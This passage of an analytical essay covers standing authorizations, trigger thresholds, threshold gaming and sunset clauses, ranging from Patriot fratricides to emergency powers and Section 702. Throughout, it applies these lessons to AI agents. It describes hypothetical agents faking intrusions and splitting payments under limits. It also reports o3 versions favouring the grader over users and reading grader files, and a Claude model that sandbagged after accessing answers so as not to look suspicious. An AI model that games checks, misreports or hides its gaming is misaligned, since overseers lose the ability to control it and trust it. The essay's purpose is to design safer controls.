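People can also get the determination wrong. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, on its captain's order, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the Aegis system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending toward the ship. The crew were in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time, and the investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort what was on their screens. Mythos 5 similarly misread its evidence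 as supporting the conclusion it was already acting on.

Patriot, a land-based air defense system, can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which operators must order each launch, or in an automatic mode, in which it fires at qualifying threats unless operators stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. In April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile.

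Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado's loss in 2004. The rule for recognizing radar-hunting missiles was very broad because it covered models from all over the world, not only those Iraq might have had. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had a poorer picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

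A person had a say in that engagement, but the separation was mostly nominal because almost all the crew's information came from the machine they were supposed to check.

Humans had even less control in the case of the F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the operators had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false missile appeared, they received an order to bring the launchers to "ready", which they understood as preparation. The system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers completed the conditions for a launch, and it fired without the operators deciding to launch.

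The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It praised the system's record against missiles but found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had worked very poorly. It also criticized the largely automatic operating style, which suited heavy missile attacks. In 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended that operators be more involved and have more control.

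With those numbers, a rule that performs well in tests can do badly in the field. Suppose a battery's software mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A server agent has the same problem, because nearly all the activity it sees comes from legitimate users. A trigger's reliability depends on how rare the real condition is, and the person who writes the rule may have in mind a much more dangerous setting than the one where the machine will run.

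In one famous case, a person decided that the condition had not been met. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which had been out of contact with its command for two days. Officers aboard thought they were under attack. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), writes that the submarine was already authorized to use nuclear torpedoes without asking Moscow. One officer, Vasili Arkhipov, didn't believe the Americans were attacking and refused his consent, which under Soviet procedure prevented the launch.

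Arkhipov was as hot, tired and badly informed as the others on board B-59, so better conditions for judgment can't explain why he refused to fire. He had a veto, and the officers who wanted to fire couldn't overrule him. The Patriot crews also had a formal veto, but their training discouraged them from using it, and they had only one minute to decide. It would be unwise to conclude from Arkhipov's refusal that people will generally refuse when they should, given what happened on the Vincennes and that most of Anthropic's testers failed to reject a dangerous command.

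### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy on such weapons is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed January 2023 as the latest update. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed schedule for revision before then. In July, Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as pending. The requirements below are from the 2023 text.

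The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the news outlet NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

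Another definition, of semi-autonomous weapons, makes almost exactly the distinction between a trigger and a determination. With these weapons, a person has selected the individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A general class, such as one model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group. An operator who picks out three tanks has therefore made the determination, but if the operator tells the weapon to attack any tank of that model, the operator has written only a trigger and the weapon is autonomous.

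For autonomous weapons, much of the required human judgment comes early. Three senior officials must approve a system before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. They have to verify, among other things, that:

- it has performed adequately in realistic tests, including against an adversary's likely countermeasures
- operators understand its displays and know how to switch it off
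- it will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask for further input
- lawyers have reviewed it.

Commanders and operators exercise judgment later, when they decide where to use the weapon and whether to activate it. The relevant human decisions may be hours or years old by the time the weapon selects a target. That can be adequate if conditions still resemble those the reviewers had in mind, so the directive requires a new review when the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Such a review ought to find mismatches like the missile rule that was broad enough to cover the Tornado, although a battery in a war zone can't wait for three officials in Washington to complete one.

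The directive's exceptions are wide. Systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Aegis and Patriot qualify when they shoot down missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which makes the safeguard subject to an emergency power. The directive doesn't cover cyber operations, so a military version of the server agent would fall outside it.

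### What happens when nobody answers

Under human supervision, a machine can either act unless someone says no or wait until someone says yes. This default matters only when the supervisor doesn't answer in time. If the company's engineer answers 95 out of 100 pages before the agent has to act, the default determines what happens in the other five cases. If the engineer sleeps through every page, the person who chose the default has made all the decisions.

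Oktenli argues that letting a machine act by default takes authority away from the commander. When the machine finishes before anyone can intervene, he writes, "The commander owns the consequence but never owned the decision." He proposes that the machine pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization doesn't arrive within a set time. Less serious and reversible actions, such as moving a sensor, could go ahead without approval.

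The argument goes too far if it means that an unreviewed action is always unauthorized. A captain who activates an Aegis firing statement has made a decision about a class of cases and can reasonably be held to it. Oktenli is right about contacts that fit the statement's words but not what the captain intended. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died in a case of this kind, and a pause might have saved them.

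Waiting is also a decision to accept whatever happens if the machine does nothing. That may be harmless when an agent is waiting to delete a file, but when a missile is approaching a ship, it leaves the outcome to the attacker. Americans for Responsible Innovation faces this problem in its proposal that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. The proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which have the longest record of automatic fire. Five seconds is also short for real deliberation. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, which did not involve combat, participants took a median of 16 seconds to judge even the briefest description of an agent's request.

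A sensible default depends on which mistake people could repair afterward. The server agent should therefore isolate a machine without waiting for an answer, but wait for one before wiping a disk. Missile defense is harder because firing wrongly and failing to fire can both kill people. The operator can mainly narrow the trigger to fit the actual threat and switch off the automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are nearby.

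A default can govern what an agent assumes as well as what it does. In the cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 treated every system as simulated until it received unmistakable proof that one was real. An operator could reverse that default by instructing the agent to treat any system not named in its task as real and off limits, and by blocking connections to those systems in case the agent doesn't comply. The agent would then need evidence before continuing an attack.

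## Gaming the threshold

Threshold gaming is deliberate, unlike the error of the Vincennes crew, who mistakenly believed that an attack was under way. Someone who wants to use a power or escape a limit can use a pretext, declaring that a condition holds when their real reason for acting is something else. They can also change the quantity that the rule measures, or shape their own actions to fit just inside a limit.

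The server agent could report an engineer's late login as an intrusion because isolating the machine is the quickest way to finish its task. It could run a scan so aggressive that it sets off the intrusion alarm. And since the rule in the earlier example requires more confidence for isolations that cost over $500, the agent could put the cost of downtime at $495.

### The national energy emergency

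On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), he called the country's capacity to produce, transport, refine and generate energy "far too inadequate". He said that high prices were hurting people on low and fixed incomes, that hostile foreign actors had targeted energy infrastructure, and that the grid was becoming unreliable just as new technology was about to need much more power. He blamed the previous administration, as well as state and local policies in the Northeast and on the West Coast. He told agencies to use whatever emergency powers they lawfully had to speed up energy projects, including emergency permits from the Army Corps of Engineers and emergency procedures under the Endangered Species Act.

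Critics call the declaration a pretext for promoting fossil fuels and bypassing environmental law. The order's definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and hydropower, but not wind or solar. Agencies cited the emergency when they kept coal plants from retiring and cut back environmental reviews. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, points out that the same administration set out to "kill the wind industry in America". He argues that its hostility to renewable energy contributed to the 2025 cancellation of $35 billion in clean energy investments and at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity, enough for almost 10 million homes.

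The administration could answer that wind and solar plants generate power only when the weather allows. Trump complained in the order of an "intermittent" supply as well as an inadequate one, and an official worried about blackouts might reasonably give priority to plants that run on demand. That would explain leaving wind out of the faster procedures, but it is a poor explanation for obstructing wind farms that private companies wanted to build, because even intermittent power adds to supply. Diamond works for an environmental law organization and is not neutral, but his argument is stronger on this point.

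A pretext can rest on true facts. Energy may well have been expensive and demand may have been rising fast. The dispute is over whether those facts were the reason for using the powers, and the law barely requires that they were. According to Diamond, nearly 100 emergency provisions have no real condition except the declaration. One of them lifts limits on the president's power to direct investment in domestic industry under the Defense Production Act, and Trump didn't have to show a shortage to use it.

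Motive is hard to prove. The Supreme Court looked behind the official reason when the first Trump administration tried to add a citizenship question to the census, but only after a strong showing of bad faith. A more practical test is whether the person who declares an emergency also acts as if it were real where doing so brings no advantage. A server agent that has found an intruder should page the engineer, preserve the evidence and stop trusting files from that machine. If it isolates the server but does none of these things, somebody should check whether there was an intruder.

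### China's circuit breaker

A stock market circuit breaker is a standing authorization to halt trading when prices move by a set amount. Chinese regulators introduced one on January 1, 2016, after shares in large Chinese companies lost 45% of their value over three months in 2015. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of those shares, moved 5% from its last close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

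Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the timeline in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On January 4, the first trading day under the new rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., which triggered a 15-minute halt. By 1:33, after trading resumed, it was down 7%. On January 7, the market opened at 9:30 and reached the first limit at 9:42 and the second at 9:58, so investors had about 13 minutes of trading all day. Regulators suspended the rule starting the next morning.

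The usual explanation is the "magnet effect". An investor who planned to sell gradually over the afternoon sees that the market may close within minutes, so she sells everything now at a worse price. Other investors do the same, and their selling pushes the index to the limit. Knowing the rule leads them to change the quantity it measures, but "gaming" is a harsh word for this because few of them, if any, want a halt.

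Jian and colleagues tested this with second-by-second prices of contracts on the index. As the index fell toward a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, and traders demanded more immediate trades while the supply of standing offers stayed about the same. In a period without circuit breakers, when the index made a move big enough to have triggered one, the distance to the would-be limit did not predict jumps. This is decent evidence, though the rule lasted only four trading days, and investors who had just been through a crash might have panicked anyway.

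The American record is much longer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a circuit breaker and compares the model's predictions with American data. The data were trades from 2013 to 2020 in contracts that closely track the S&P 500, according to Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market neared its limit, volatility and trading volume rose, and price movements tilted further toward sharp falls. Jian and colleagues found no rise in volatility, but they had removed price jumps before measuring it, so the two teams may have seen much the same behavior.

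A trigger is unreliable if the people it affects can manipulate the measurement that sets it off. For the server agent, those people include attackers. An attacker who knows that the company allows three isolations a day could stage three noisy break-ins on unimportant machines and then attack a fourth. An attacker could also plant signs of an intrusion on the server that takes customers' orders, so that the agent isolates it and stops the company's sales.

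### Deposits and contracts just under a limit

American banks must report to the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Someone with $27,000 to hide might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. This is called structuring, and it is illegal. The definition covers transactions of any amount, at one bank or several, on one day or many, if the purpose is to avoid the report.

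Purpose separates a crime from ordinary business here. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it every evening has done nothing wrong, yet the bank sees the same three deposits. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which the Treasury's financial crime unit issued with other regulators, therefore tells banks that transactions near $10,000 do not alone require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also have some reason to suspect evasion.

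Public officials do something similar with contracts. Colombia's national government buys through auctions, and the auction is simpler if the official's own estimate of the contract's value is below a threshold. In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) give the example of an official who needs something worth $7,250 when the threshold is $7,112. The official can shift the contract below the threshold by writing down $6,900, or split it into two contracts of $4,000 each. Splitting is illegal in Colombia, but shifting is not. In about 120,000 contracts from 2018 to early 2024, Ivars and Olave Cruz found that the number of contracts spiked at each threshold and dropped sharply immediately above it. Officials mainly used shifting at the lower threshold and seem to have mainly used splitting at the higher one.

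The harm from gaming a threshold varies a lot. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid on contracts below certain new thresholds. Contracts clustered just below the thresholds, and the probability that a manipulated contract went to a firm with anonymous owners tripled. In Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz found no effect of manipulation on the number of bidders or on how often the same firms won, and the government paid slightly less. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that manipulation of Italian public works contracts reduced the number of bidders but improved several other outcomes.

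The Czech and Colombian results probably differ because the officials escaped different checks. Colombian officials had to hold an auction either way and couldn't choose who took part, while Czech officials escaped open competition. An operator can likewise ask which check an agent would escape by gaming a threshold. An estimate of $495 that avoids a clerk's signature may do no harm, but one that avoids the only fraud check could be expensive.

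### Counting what piles up

Economists detect this kind of gaming by looking for excess mass, meaning more cases just under a limit than there would be without it. They estimate the expected number from the counts farther from the limit, or from a period before the limit existed. If O is the observed count and E the expected count:

excess mass = (O − E) / E

To see whether chance could explain the excess, they can compare it with the normal variation in such a count. If payments arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count:

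standard deviations above expected = (O − E) / √E

Suppose a company's purchasing agents may each pay up to $500 without approval. The company expects 250 payments between $475 and $500 in a quarter and finds 400. The excess mass is 150/250, or 60%. The standard deviation is about 15.8, so the count is about 9.5 standard deviations above the expected number, which effectively rules out chance.

This result depends on 250 being the right number of payments to expect. If the company should have expected 350, the same 400 would be 2.7 standard deviations high. Payments may also not be independent. If they always came in batches of five, the count would vary much more, and the result would fall from 9.5 standard deviations to about 4.2.

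Even a clear excess of purchases just below a limit can have an innocent cause. Many goods cost $499 because shops like that price, and a regular supplier's standard order might come to $480. An agent might also choose a cheaper product because it has a limit, which is one purpose of having limits. The Czech study accounted for ordinary price patterns by comparing contracts before and after the reform. Ivars and Olave Cruz compared government bodies that had similar budgets but faced different thresholds because they fell on opposite sides of a legal cutoff.

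An operator of AI agents can run a better test than either by randomly giving copies of the same agent a limit of $500 or $650. If payments cluster just below each limit, shop prices can't be the cause. Honest thrift still could be, so someone would have to check for multiple payments to the same supplier for parts of one purchase. Payments above the limit also help distinguish the two. If the agent shifts purchases to below the limit, about as many payments will be missing above it as are added below. Splitting purchases increases the total number of payments and can involve purchases far above the limit.

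The test indicates that about 150 of the 400 payments are surplus, but not which ones. It is of little use for an agent that makes ten payments a year. It would also miss an agent that split a $4,900 purchase into uneven payments of $200 to $450, because those payments would not cluster at $500.

### What training can teach a model about checks

An AI agent can behave this way without a criminal's motives if training has taught it to pass checks, whatever the checks are for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, looks for this tendency. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model that serves its user looks identical to one that aims for a high score as long as the grader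 rewards what the user wants.

The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents in which the grader rewarded one style of computer code and users preferred the opposite. The two styles were swapped in the second copy's documents. The documents described only these preferences, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy then wrote code in the style that the grader rewarded in its documents, the model was following the grader.

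They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones when it conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run.

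Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

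In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so they mainly made it honest when it believed honesty would score well.

This bears on triggers because a permission check, like a grader, accepts or rejects what the agent does, and the agent may learn what it accepts. An agent with this tendency could treat "no payment over $500" as a test to pass and neglect the rule's purpose, which is to have a person see large purchases. But Højmark and colleagues did not test standing authorizations, and no model in their study split a payment. They used mostly short programming tasks and versions of one model that had not gone through safety training. Their results make gaming by agents more plausible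 but don't show how often a released product would do it.

In the paper's tests, versions of o3 searched for the grader's files or read them in up to a third of attempts, depending on the test. The paper also cites Anthropic's description of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the answers to a test, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that reasons this way would avoid a pattern as obvious as 400 payments of $490, so its gaming would be harder to detect.

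### Ten payments of $490

If a purchasing agent needs $4,900 of equipment and may pay up to $500 at a time, ten payments of $490 all pass. Each check compares $490 with $500, finds it lower and approves. A second rule, that the agent may spend no more than $1,000 in any 24 hours, changes the outcome:

| Payment | Total if approved | $500 limit alone | With the $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $490 | Approved | Approved |
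| 2 | $980 | Approved | Approved |
| 3 | $1,470 | Approved | Refused |
| 4 to 10 | Up to $4,900 | Approved | Refused |

The agent can now spend $980 before it has to ask. The cap should cover a rolling 24 hours, because one that resets at midnight would allow $980 at 11:59 p.m. and another $980 two minutes later. The agent could still get around a rolling cap by spreading the purchase over five days, so the company might add a monthly cap or count all payments for one purchase together.

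A cap also limits only the payments it counts. American banks have this problem with cash, because each bank adds up a customer's deposits at its own branches and may not know about that customer's deposits at other banks. A company can avoid the problem more easily with its agents and sub-agents by sending all their payments through one account with one running total.

Caps stop legitimate work on busy days, such as when an office moves and needs ten desks. Several agents that share one cap may also hurry to spend before the others use it up, much as Chinese investors hurried to sell before the market closed. Reserving part of the cap for each agent would reduce the rush but leave some of the money unused.

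### Precise rules and vague standards

A precise rule, such as a $500 limit, is predictable and easy to check, but anyone who wants to avoid it knows exactly what amount to stay under. A vague standard, such as "ask before any large purchase", is harder to evade, because ten payments of $490 for the same equipment are obviously a large purchase. But a vague trigger is also easier to stretch, as Weimar's presidents found with the words "seriously disturbed or endangered". If a purchasing agent may exceed its limit "when urgently needed", it can decide that almost anything is urgent.

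Vague words favor a holder of power who also interprets them, as in the energy emergency, but they can make evasion much riskier when somebody else interprets them. The structuring law combines a precise reporting limit with a broad ban on evading it. The limit is precise, so honest customers know when a report is required. The ban depends on the customer's purpose, so dividing up cash to avoid a report is illegal even if the method is new. But innocent people can look guilty under this ban, and someone has to investigate.

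Keeping the threshold secret is a weak defense against AI agents, even though it would stop investors from rushing toward a limit as they did in China. An agent that learns only whether each payment went through could find a limit below $1,024 to the nearest dollar in ten tries by halving the range each time. Versions of o3 read their grader's files, so an agent might find the limit even faster by reading the file that contains it. Secrecy also gives up a benefit of disclosure, because the agents Yang and colleagues tested stopped proposing unauthorized actions once they knew the limits. It is better to publish the limit and keep secret which payments a person will audit.

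Requiring several independent signals makes a trigger harder to fake. Chen, quoted by Vereckey, doubts that price alone is a good basis for a circuit breaker and wants regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working properly. He saw no obvious sign of such a failure in March 2020, when the American breaker halted trading four times. Using a different signal may also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a mathematical model to argue that a halt based on volatility would weaken the magnet effect. But traders can also move volatility, so the gain may be smaller once they know the rule.

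Requiring extra signals to agree before a system acts makes it slower and causes it to miss more real cases. Suppose two intrusion detectors each catch 90% of real intrusions and each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If their errors are independent and the server agent may act only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.01% of harmless events, but the agent catches only 81% of intrusions. If both detectors read the same log, their errors are not independent, and an attacker who can edit that log can fool both at once.

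Raising the limit is simpler and sometimes sensible. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the US Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds for banks and may also take into account how long a bank has known a customer. A higher limit means fewer honest people have to do the paperwork, but it doesn't end the gaming. In Ivars and Olave Cruz's model, raising the threshold makes officials more likely to split contracts, because each part can then be large enough to be worth a separate auction.

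Most standing authorizations should probably grant the permission in precise terms and forbid evasion in broad ones. The purchasing agent could pay up to $500 at a time and $1,000 in any 24 hours, with all payments toward one purchase counted as one payment. Someone other than the agent would have to decide what counts as one purchase, because the agent could otherwise describe ten desks for the same office as ten purchases.

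## Expiry dates and renewal

A purchasing agent's $500 limit may suit a company in January but not in December, after prices have risen, the agent has moved to a different model and the manager who set the limit has left. An expiry date prompts someone to review the permission, and legislatures put sunset clauses into emergency and security laws for the same purpose.

Lauenroth (2025) explains in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that a permanent law continues unless someone repeals it, while a law with a sunset clause ends unless someone renews it. The clause therefore moves the burden from those who want to end a power to those who want to keep it. The difference is large in the United States, because presidents usually veto bills that reduce their own power. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators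 if everyone votes. If the power is about to expire, either 218 representatives or 51 senators can end it by voting against renewal. The president then has to explain why the power is still necessary, and so has a reason to disclose how officials have used it.

An expiry date loses this advantage when the holder of a power can renew it alone, as Hitler did with the Enabling Act in 1943. American presidents can also renew national emergencies alone, although Congress once had a strong check on them.

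### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, Senator Charles Mathias discovered that President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration for the Korean War was still in force, and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. A Senate committee found four outdated emergencies in all, which gave the president access to hundreds of statutory powers. Its work led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Goitein described the results in her 2024 Senate testimony.

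The act required presidents to publish each declaration, name the powers they would use and report the spending every six months. An emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it. Since the president could do that alone, Congress kept two checks. A simple majority in each house could end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. Congress also had to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency.

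The Supreme Court removed the first check in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case about whether one house of Congress could overturn a decision to let a man stay in the country. The court held that Congress can take back authority it has granted by statute only through legislation that passes both houses and goes to the president. Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

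Congress neglected the second check. By Goitein's count, it should have met more than 90 times to review existing emergencies. Before 2019, members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency, and the president revoked that emergency before they could vote. If Congress skipped a review, the emergency continued anyway. Congress also had less to review, since the executive branch apparently stopped sending most of the spending reports more than twenty years ago.

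In February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Congress voted in March and again in September to end it. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and the attempts to override him failed, the first in the House and the second in the Senate. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden had already promised to end it that May, and he signed the resolution.

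As of May 2024, presidents had declared 79 national emergencies under the act, and 43 were still in force. The average emergency had lasted nearly a decade, and the oldest dated from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Presidents had declared 72 of the 79 solely or mainly to impose economic sanctions, which they treat as ordinary foreign policy.

The number has grown since then. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Спецрежимный президент* (2026), counted 23 declarations by Trump as of late August 2026, a record for any president. That count apparently covers both his terms, so some of the 23 are already among the 79. The latest, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), relies on the main sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year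 in a Row* that in September Trump also extended the emergency President Bush declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The yearly expiry date has some use. Presidents have usually revoked non-sanctions emergencies or let them expire once the threat had passed. An expiry date that the holder can extend alone still helps end powers the holder no longer wants, but it does very little to end those the holder wants to keep.

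The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Chip Roy in the U.S. House of Representatives, would reverse the default by ending a new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved both the declaration and the specific powers the president wanted. Each yearly renewal would also need approval, including those of existing emergencies. If Congress didn't approve, the president couldn't declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. Such a rule would have stopped Hindenburg from reissuing his July 1930 decree in a new version. If committees didn't act within ten days, the question would move forward without them, so nobody could prevent a vote by delay.

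However, the bill exempts emergencies that rely only on the sanctions law, which would leave most of the 79 under the present rules. Goitein recommends the same 30-day limit and would deal with sanctions in separate legislation. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, also calls for reform. Support from such different groups may not be enough, because the bill needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

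### Whether temporary measures end

Bar-Siman-Tov, in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, found that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied had expired. Many scholars assume that legislatures nearly always renew such laws. He also found that temporary laws rose from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.41% in the nineteenth.

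This is good evidence that sunset clauses can end laws, but weaker evidence about emergency powers, since temporary laws cover many subjects and some expire because they have done their job. Bar-Siman-Tov also found that Israeli practice didn't fit the theory that legislators use temporary laws to experiment and learn. Finn and Ip's case studies of counterterrorism laws are less encouraging. Legislators often extended those laws without new information or further debate, and when a law did lapse, it was often because of outside politics.

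*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments on the psychology of renewal. Participants from a nearly representative online panel of Jewish Israelis read a proposal to let the security service use physical measures when interrogating Jewish Israelis in terrorism cases, then said whether they would approve it.

In the first experiment, with 1,206 people, the researchers varied how long the policy would last and how long it had already been in place. Approval was 59% when the policy was new and 75% when it already existed. Six months in place raised approval about as much as five years did. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the policy had worked, though some may have assumed it had because someone was proposing to extend it.

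The promise of an end date had less effect. For a new policy, 60% approved a temporary version and 55% a permanent one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 402 people, about 53% approved the policy whether it was set to last six months or had no stated limit. But when people who had refused the unlimited version were then asked about a six-month one, 11% accepted it.

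Of the 395 people in the third experiment, about 39% rejected the policy, 44% chose one of three temporary versions and 18% chose a permanent one. Among the temporary versions, the shortest was the most popular, whether it lasted six months or a year, so whoever writes the list of options has some influence over the result.

Motsenok and colleagues see support here for a "sunset paradox", in which a time limit persuades some people to accept a measure they would otherwise refuse, and people are readier to extend the measure once it exists. The second claim is better supported than the first. In the earlier experiments, 41% to 47% of people rejected a new policy when they saw only one version of it, not much more than the 39% who rejected it when they could choose between a temporary and a permanent version. Most people who chose the temporary version would therefore probably have accepted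 a permanent one, and for them the time limit made the policy milder.

Lauenroth argues that critics of sunset clauses mistake correlation for causation. That is a fair answer to case studies, but not to the first experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned people to a new or an existing policy. The participants were members of the public judging a single harsh measure, so legislators or managers might respond less strongly. Still, a company could reasonably ask its managers whether they would grant an agent's permission today, rather than whether they want to extend it. Nobody has tested whether changing the question removes the effect.

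### Section 702 and the value of a deadline

Lauenroth's main example of a useful deadline is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time but doesn't approve each target, so Section 702 is a standing authorization. It covered an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between targets and Americans, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant.

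Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, after revelations that FBI employees had misused the data. It made 56 changes that year, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026), and wrote into law the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches for Americans' data. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The intelligence director's office called the 2025 increase slight, although it was about a third.

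The deadline plausibly helped, since officials who need a renewal have a reason to fix problems before the vote. Lawfare, a national security law publication, credits both the 2024 law and the FBI's own measures for the bureau's improved compliance. But fewer searches could also mean that the FBI is missing useful information, and CyberScoop reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers show.

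The 2026 deadline produced a less orderly debate. Congress first extended the date by ten days, to April 30. It then added 45 days, and The Washington Times (2026) reported a House vote of 261 to 111. The House had passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate didn't take it up. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that President Trump then chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, and that Democrats opposed an extension. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, and the dispute over the appointment played a large part.

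The surveillance continued after the lapse because orders already in force run until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court had approved a new set on March 17, 2026, so the Brennan Center for Justice calculates that collection can go on until March 2027. Companies might refuse to cooperate, but Yahoo tried that during a similar gap in 2008 and the court ruled against it. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual probable-cause court order for each target. In AI-agent terms, they would go back from a standing authorization to something closer to per-action approval.

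In June, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Other lawmakers want to put the renewal into the annual defense bill, though negotiators hadn't decided whether to do so as of November 18. Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that mass surveillance is too important for a bill that Congress has to pass. The objection is sound whatever one thinks of Section 702, because a member who opposes the renewal would have to vote against the whole defense bill. That puts the burden back on those who want the power to end.

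### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stronger version of the deadline in a 2004 article, *The Emergency Constitution*. The executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that legislators wouldn't have to rely on information selected by the government. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

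The argument for requiring a larger majority at each renewal is that nearly everyone supports emergency measures just after a real attack, but support narrows as the danger fades. The rising threshold would let a growing minority of skeptics end the powers without having to win an election. It would also make it safer to vote for the powers at the start.

| Arrangement | What keeps the power going | What ends it against the president's wishes |
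|---|---|---|
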